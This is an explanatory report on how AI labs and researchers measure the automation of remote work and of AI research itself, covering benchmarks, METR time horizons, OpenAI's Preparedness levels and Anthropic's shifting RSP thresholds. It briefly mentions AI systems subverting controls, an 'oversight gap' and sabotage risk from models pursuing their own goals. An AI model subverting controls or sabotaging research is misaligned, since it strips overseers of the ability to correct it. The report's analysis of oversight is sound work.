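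The Center puts the July 2026 record, set by Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%, slightly below the 16.1% that Import AI reported. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% on its leaderboard, a difference of one project out of 240 (51 versus 50).

Some of this rise comes from giving the agents more resources. In the early tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July, an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The later figures are probably a better guide to what AI can do, but the increase overstates how much the models themselves improved.

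The measured automation rate also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. For GPT-5.5, the automated judge produced an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

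A score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work done in teams, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

OpenAI's GDPval tests shorter pieces of work. It covers 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, so one with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. The leading model had reached 74% by February 2026, but that is a share of these tasks, not of the economy or even of the hours worked in those 44 occupations.

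More recent GDPval results often come from an independent version in which an AI judge compares models' work with that of other models. It reports an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, instead of a percentage. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a score of 1861, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means the judge would prefer Opus 5's work about 64% of the time. These scores don't show how either model compares with a person, because the independent version includes no human work.

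Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to pick domains by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers chip design, quantitative trading, cybersecurity and eight other fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing new models, but it would be a poor basis for a threshold about the share of work automated, because it concentrates on work where people already have good reason to use AI.

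The Anthropic Economic Index measures use of Anthropic's model Claude by matching a sample of conversations to the tasks that the US government lists for each occupation. In the first edition, in February 2025, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters in about 4%. By January 2026, the 36% had risen to 49% in data pooled from all the reports. Pooling keeps every task that has appeared in any report, so the percentage can't fall. The percentage also doesn't show how many people in an occupation use Claude, or whether they kept what it produced.

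Freelance markets offer some of the best records of what people have stopped doing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. AI seems to have changed what clients would pay for as well as how much they bought.

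A 7% fall in demand does not mean that AI automated 7% of the work. Clients may have done some of it themselves with AI's help, dropped some, or combined it with other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work, but the finding is plausible, and these larger projects would partly offset the losses in any measure of total demand.

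These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. A model can write a good quotation for a medical equipment supplier, one of GDPval's tasks, and be unable to deliver five finished animations of a pair of earbuds, one of RLI's. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where models are strong. RLI consists mostly of multimedia projects, where a single corrupt file or a video that stops after eight seconds can make the whole project fail. Neither gives credit for partial completion, but other measures do. The 65% that the leading models scored on Epoch AI's own work in October 2026 was the share of a marking scheme that they satisfied, according to Hong and colleagues. A model could satisfy two-thirds of the requirements on every task and finish none of the tasks to an employer's standard.

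### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the best-known claims about automation at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, though programmers would still have to specify what the software was for.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Critics took the forecast to be about software in general, and when the six months ran out in September, they said it had failed. In October he said that it had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Those firms were among the heaviest users of AI, so this was a much easier test than the critics' one. He also had not said whether a line counts as written by AI if a programmer rewrites half of it, or whether to count code that people discard.

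Even if the forecast had been correct, the overall speedup would have been smaller than it seemed to imply. Suppose AI wrote 90% of the lines, and those lines had previously taken 90% of the coding time. A researcher who spends 30% of the week coding would then work 1.37 times as fast. But people tend to delegate the easy parts first. If those lines had taken only half the coding time, the researcher would work 1.18 times as fast.

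Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter as they had in 2021–2024. This figure measures output rather than AI's share of the lines, so it can keep growing after that share reaches 100%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies about research speed, stressing that the assumptions were his own and that some colleagues disagreed. He began with a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is the amount of code, raised to the power *a*, times the amount of everything else, raised to the power 1 − *a*. Here *a* is the share of time spent coding before AI, which Kwa put at one half. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83 times.

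An eightfold rise in code is much more than the earlier speed-up formula permits. If coding takes half of all hours and researchers do their tasks in fixed proportions, instantaneous coding could at most double a researcher's output, and the amount of code would double with it. So either researchers now do work that uses more code, or a line of code is worth less than it was.

Kwa's argument takes the first possibility. He generalised the formula to allow for how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, and found that this hardly affects the answer. For three values of the elasticity, an eightfold rise in code implies the following:

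| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The differences in coding time and in speed-up per hour nearly cancel.

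The result is much more sensitive to the other inputs. Kwa was unsure whether coding took half of researchers' time before AI. If it took 30%, the simple formula gives 1.9 times instead of 2.8. The calculation also treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2023, and most of the objections are to this assumption.

AI may use more lines of code than people do for the same task. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to a little over fourfold, and the speed-up to about 2.1. Kwa doubted that longer code explained much more of the rise than this. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two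 quarters without the models' code becoming noticeably more verbose.

Much of the new code may also be of little use. A programmer who replied to Kwa described making many small changes that would not have been worth the effort before, and testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often. Another person who replied questioned whether researchers divide their time sensibly. Code is easy to count and companies like to announce how much they produce, so staff may be writing more than the research needs. One of Kwa's colleagues thought the real increase might be about 2.5 times, after allowing for wordy and nearly worthless code. The simple formula then gives a speed-up of 1.6.

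The denominator also makes Anthropic's average harder to interpret. The company divided by "active contributors", meaning anyone who had written code for it in the previous twelve months, so the average would fall if sales staff began to submit small programs and rise if occasional contributors stopped. And much of the code goes into products rather than research.

After allowing for several of these problems, Kwa's central estimate was a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding tools alone. Given the objections, any figure from about 1.5 upwards looks reasonable, and Kwa agreed that it could be below two. AI progress as a whole would speed up less than the researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of that overall progress.

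Better data could narrow the range. One reply proposed taking large samples of code written by people and by AI, and having AI delete every line it could without changing what the programs do. The difference in what remained would show how much of the eightfold increase was padding. Sorting the samples into research and product code would address another objection. Anthropic has the code to do both.

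## When does an AI count as able to do AI research?

Some companies and forecasters define the ability to do AI research by the job an AI could take over, and others by how much faster AI progress becomes. An AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. It might do all of a company's coding while a shortage of computing power holds progress back, or it might supply a few excellent ideas a year that speed up progress while the researchers all keep their jobs.

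### The levels in use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels for AI self-improvement as well as for biological and cyber risks. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can recursively self-improve, meaning that AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the same. OpenAI accepts either a leading or a lagging indicator of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth as long as in 2024, "sustainably for several months". At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

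These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026 but was still using the framework's levels a few weeks later, when it rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, critical for cybersecurity, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines separate levels for acceleration and automation. In the February 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if people can use it, or have used it, to speed up AI development so that progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI", at roughly the same total cost.

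Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors built their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing.

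| Level | What it requires | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | A superhuman research scientist | Human scientists, though OpenAI does not specify which |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Model generations arrive five times as fast for several months | Progress in 2024 |
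| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example twofold | Progress from 2020 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI does all the work of "any team" at similar cost | Google's own research teams |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | The company's best engineer |

Some of these definitions are ambiguous. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and Google might automate a small group that tunes data filters years before the group that plans its largest training runs. OpenAI's High level refers to every researcher, so it is unclear whether the level is reached if a tenth of them get ten assistants' worth of help and the rest get little.

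The superhuman coder has the most exact definition, which amounts to 900 times the coding labour (30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed). Kokotajlo and his co-authors still expected it to make algorithmic progress only about five times as fast, because researchers would have to choose experiments and wait for the results. OpenAI's lagging indicator uses the same fivefold rate, so an AI that could only write code might bring OpenAI to Critical without being close to a superhuman scientist. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which a company would presumably reach much sooner.

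### Could anyone show that OpenAI had reached Critical?

One critic of the framework argued that the Critical level is hardly falsifiable as written. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. It also names no test for the superhuman research scientist. The critic also pointed out that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

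The lagging indicator would also come late. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would have built six new generations before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed, and made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 pace.

The critic is right that the acceleration is hard to measure, though "hardly falsifiable" is a little strong. The critic cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about 1.8 either side of the middle. If OpenAI measured both the old and new rates of progress with that much uncertainty, and the errors were independent, a measured fivefold acceleration would have a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 11. OpenAI could therefore tell that progress was faster than in 2024, but not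 whether it was three times as fast or eight. In practice the uncertainty is probably larger, since many recent gains come from later stages of training that researchers measure less precisely.

The critic proposed replacing the level with a threshold outsiders could check. OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, measured by METR, passed two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would make the decision.

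The closest OpenAI has come to a reply is the internal data it began publishing in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's measurements as preliminary and does not supply the missing definitions. It argues that the law should require AI companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

### Benchmarks of research engineering

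The most direct way to test whether AI can do research is to give it research problems. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip or running small experiments to predict how best to use a large training budget. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When experts and AI agents both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

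So the same models were well above or well below expert level, depending on the time allowed. They made quick gains and then stalled, while people kept improving. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but a threshold based on such a test still needs to specify a time limit as well as a score.

RE-Bench also makes research easier in ways that probably favour AI. Each problem stands alone, has a clear goal and gives a numerical score that the agent can check any number of times. OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, is closer to a real project, since models have to reproduce 20 published papers from scratch, but other people have already come up with the ideas and found that they worked. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, complain that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect how researchers think of ideas and choose among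 them. They do cite one early experiment on choosing, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts.

### Time horizons

The two-month proposal relies on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress towards automated research. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, people who work on AI constantly repost the chart, and the group behind *AI 2027* has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

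*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, divides the method into three steps. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and then find the length at which that chance is 50%. The fitted curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the model succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

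A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for two days' work. When Chan and colleagues were writing, around March 2026, the leading 50% horizons were somewhere between five and twelve hours, but the best model reached 80% success only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using tasks from RE-Bench, a larger set of software tasks from HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models have since improved so fast that the tasks are almost too easy to measure them. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of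 about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the original forecasts much too conservative.

But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and researchers had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. METR's later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. That is 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Someone with a threshold of 24 hours could not have said whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

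*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same complaint about earlier models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart and were obviously different to use, yet their intervals overlapped substantially. The chart shows the trend over several years well but is less reliable for ranking models released close together. The post also objects that METR did not test Claude Code or Codex, the programs most engineers use to work with these models. If those programs improve performance as much as many engineers believe, METR's figures were too low.

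METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

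AI did much worse on the new tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly the pattern one would expect, because developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. The weakness matters a good deal here because designing a useful evaluation is itself AI research.

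Longer horizons are also expensive to measure. If METR paid three experts $100 an hour to do each of 50 week-long tasks, the human baseline would cost $600,000. Two-month tasks would cost about $5 million, and the models' horizon would grow by nearly half while the experts worked. Testers will increasingly have to estimate how long tasks take rather than time experts, and those estimates can all be wrong in the same direction.

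ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves are less reliable. Taking account of the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data are not enough to check.

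The date for the critic's proposal could therefore be estimated, though only roughly. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. If the task length models can handle was 40 hours in September 2026, when Astra came out, and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 340 hours in about 11 months, around August 2027. An error of a factor of 2.3 would move that date by a little over four months in either direction.

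### Watching developers work

Benchmarks measure what AI can do alone. To measure how much it helps people, METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. If METR had only surveyed the programmers, it would have reported that they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, when the measured figure was about 0.84.

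The slowdown is poor evidence about late 2026, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and these programmers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed is probably more durable, which is a good reason to be careful with staff surveys, including Anthropic's.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025. In its *February 2026 progress report*, it estimated that tasks with AI took 18% less time for programmers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger and that its method no longer worked well, because programmers were holding back tasks they expected AI to speed up, since they might have to do them by hand. If AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and has no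 effect on the other five, and the programmer submits only those other five, the trial will find no effect.

Programmers had also started running several agents at once. Someone who used to finish four two-hour tasks a day, one after another, might now run four tasks at a time, with each taking four hours, and finish eight a day. A trial that times each task would show that AI had doubled the time per task, although the programmer was finishing twice as many. METR has been looking at alternatives, such as automatically analysing transcripts of coding agents.

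A randomized trial is usually the best evidence on whether a tool helps, but this one became hard to run because the tool was popular. A company could still assign AI to whole teams or weeks instead of single tasks, but it would have to make some of its researchers work without AI for long enough to matter. Few companies would agree to that in the middle of a race.

### What companies could record

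Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would rather have companies keep records of how their research is changing. They propose more than a dozen metrics. Benchmarks and randomized trials are among them, as early signs that AI could automate research, but most of the others concern what is happening already. These are some of the less familiar ones, with the main reason each could mislead:

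| What to record | What a rise or fall could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing is replacing salaries | One very large training run also raises it |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people are needed | AI may make researchers worth more, so that companies hire |
| Researchers' time, by activity | People are moving from coding to checking and deciding | Staff may log their hours carelessly |
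| How a company divides its computing power | More of it goes to AI doing research | Wasteful agents also use a lot |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over choices that matter | It relies on people admitting it |
| What AI systems have permission to do | People have given up approving each step | Permission is not the same as use |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Oversight is failing | Companies that look harder find more |

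Chan and colleagues include many of these measures because they want to track the "oversight gap" as well as speed. The gap is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow it by freeing people to review work, or widen it by producing more than they can read. They also recommend comparing safety teams with other teams, since AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, where success is harder to measure.

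They don't think any single metric is reliable, and suggest reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. But the metrics have no cut-offs, so a company could record all of them and still have no rule for deciding when AI research counts as automated.

Headcount, computing power and the capital share would be the easiest measures to start with, since companies already have the accounts. Counting past errors that human reviewers missed would take the most effort. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of it confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of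 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in announcing a research milestone and then publishing data on it. In October 2025 Sam Altman set the goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail. The goal didn't include a test for whether OpenAI had met it.

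On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more specific than the original goal, but OpenAI published it together with the verdict. It gives no success rate and doesn't limit how much direction the human may provide. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one intervention.

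The announcement could still be true. Agents plainly were doing research tasks at OpenAI, and the definition matches what most people would expect of an intern. But almost any useful system would have met that definition, and OpenAI itself decided whether its own agents did. The milestone is also separate from the Preparedness Framework, so declaring it required no new safeguards.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, the figure that attracted the most attention. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents ran and dividing by eight, so the figure measures running time. Kahn instead described it as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) also distinguished running time from scientific output.

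A single agent running around the clock provides three agent-workdays a day, so a company could come close to 3.1 by giving each researcher one such agent. The agent's hours all count, even if it spends the night watching a training run that a person would have checked twice, or does work that the researcher throws away. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, they could do the same work in half the time and the figure would fall to about 1.6. The comparison with people is also loose, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers.

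The average doesn't show how widely usage varied between researchers. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. So the agents' time was probably concentrated among a minority of staff, which matters because the High level is defined by the help that *every* researcher gets.

Some of OpenAI's other data are more informative about the research itself. The company used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few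 people came. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power.

A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came closer to what Chan and colleagues had asked for. It covered how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI's help, and how spending on agents compares with the cost of staff. It also reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

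These figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark, but the tasks are not a random sample because researchers decide what to delegate. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the models as researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can fall even as the models improve if researchers delegate harder tasks. In September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and excluded unclear cases. If the November figures follow the same method and 30% of cases were unclear, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

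*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizons expected from models' benchmark results were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap may come from the comparison, because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and because a researcher's hasty request is harder to satisfy than a carefully written test. But hasty requests are a normal part of research, so at least some of the gap reflects how far AI is from doing a researcher's job.

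The date when a model would cross the critic's two-month threshold depends heavily on the choice of data. On METR's tasks, it would be around August 2027. If the 46% applies to tasks of about three hours and *b* equals 1 for the curve, OpenAI's internal horizon is only about two and a half hours, and the rise from 23% implies that it has been doubling roughly every five months. On those assumptions, agents would finish about one in ten three-day tasks without help and reach the two-month threshold in late 2029.

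## How did Anthropic judge whether AI had doubled its rate of progress?

Anthropic first asked its staff. Later it compared trends in its models' test scores, and in November 2026 it used forecasts to declare the threshold met. The evidence improved, but Anthropic also reworded the threshold several times, and outsiders have not seen most of the data behind the final decision.

### How the wording changed

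Version 2.0 of the RSP, from October 2024, had one threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two levels with separate safeguards. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to automate entry-level research. The higher level required effective compute to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was roughly 1,000-fold.

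In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold and dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. The new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress.

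Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI that does the same work for $5 million still counts as competitive.

The second route, "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic added that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible.

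One more update to the threshold took effect in July, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that under the new wording, Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without AI's help and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.

| Version | Date | What meets the threshold |
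|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI automates entry-level research or dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help |
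| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |

The July change can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose a company's models would gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, but gained 13 a year during their fastest period before AI contributed. Version 3.1 would require 20 points a year, and version 3.4 would require 26.

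### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a normal year, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal 9-fold, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

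Making researchers twice as productive would far less than double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve the algorithms, but much of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more chips. In Anthropic's example, if training compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold growth. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate.

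Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for improving algorithms. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Combining her assumption with Anthropic's example gives a simple formula. If AI multiplies research labour by *L* and computing power grows as before, the pace of overall progress rises by a factor of

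(1 + √*L*) / 2.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

So under the reading that Anthropic rejected in April, it could have met the threshold with progress only 20% faster than normal. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up from coding tools, 2.5 times, would also leave the company well short of doubling its rate of progress.

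The formula leaves out diminishing returns. When researchers find the easy improvements sooner, the next ones take more work, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra allows for this and arrives at about tenfold for Anthropic in late 2026, though she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Tenfold here is closer to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes than to giving each one ten assistants, because people working in a team get in one another's way.

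### Asking the staff

Anthropic's early judgments were about AI R&D-4, the ability to automate entry-level research. Benchmarks no longer helped much because its models were nearing the top scores, so Anthropic surveyed its own employees.

Anthropic surveyed 18 heavy users of its coding tool about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. When asked how much more productive it made them, they gave a median answer of 2 times, and a few very large answers raised the mean to over 3. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, wunan quoted these figures with some disbelief, and commenters recalled METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

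In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better tools around it, could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 17% of the staff believing it could. Surveying more people would narrow that range, but the respondents still might not know whether the model could do it.

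Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own, and how it had reduced that risk. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly stronger model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did roughly what the threshold would have required without having to decide whether the model had crossed it.

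Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect and removed AI R&D-4. Anthropic now had to show that its models could not do the work of large teams of experts. This was still fairly easy to show, whereas it was getting difficult to show that the models fell short of an entry-level researcher, as Anthropic had needed to do before.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, in AI or any other field. METR thought the staff survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and METR had found in its own research that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

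METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially long before then. An AI that does half of the work can speed research up enough to be dangerous, even if every respondent truthfully reports that it could not replace a colleague.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. By May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had reported the model automating research in any important field. This was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so a company deciding whether to release the next one could not have used the same argument.

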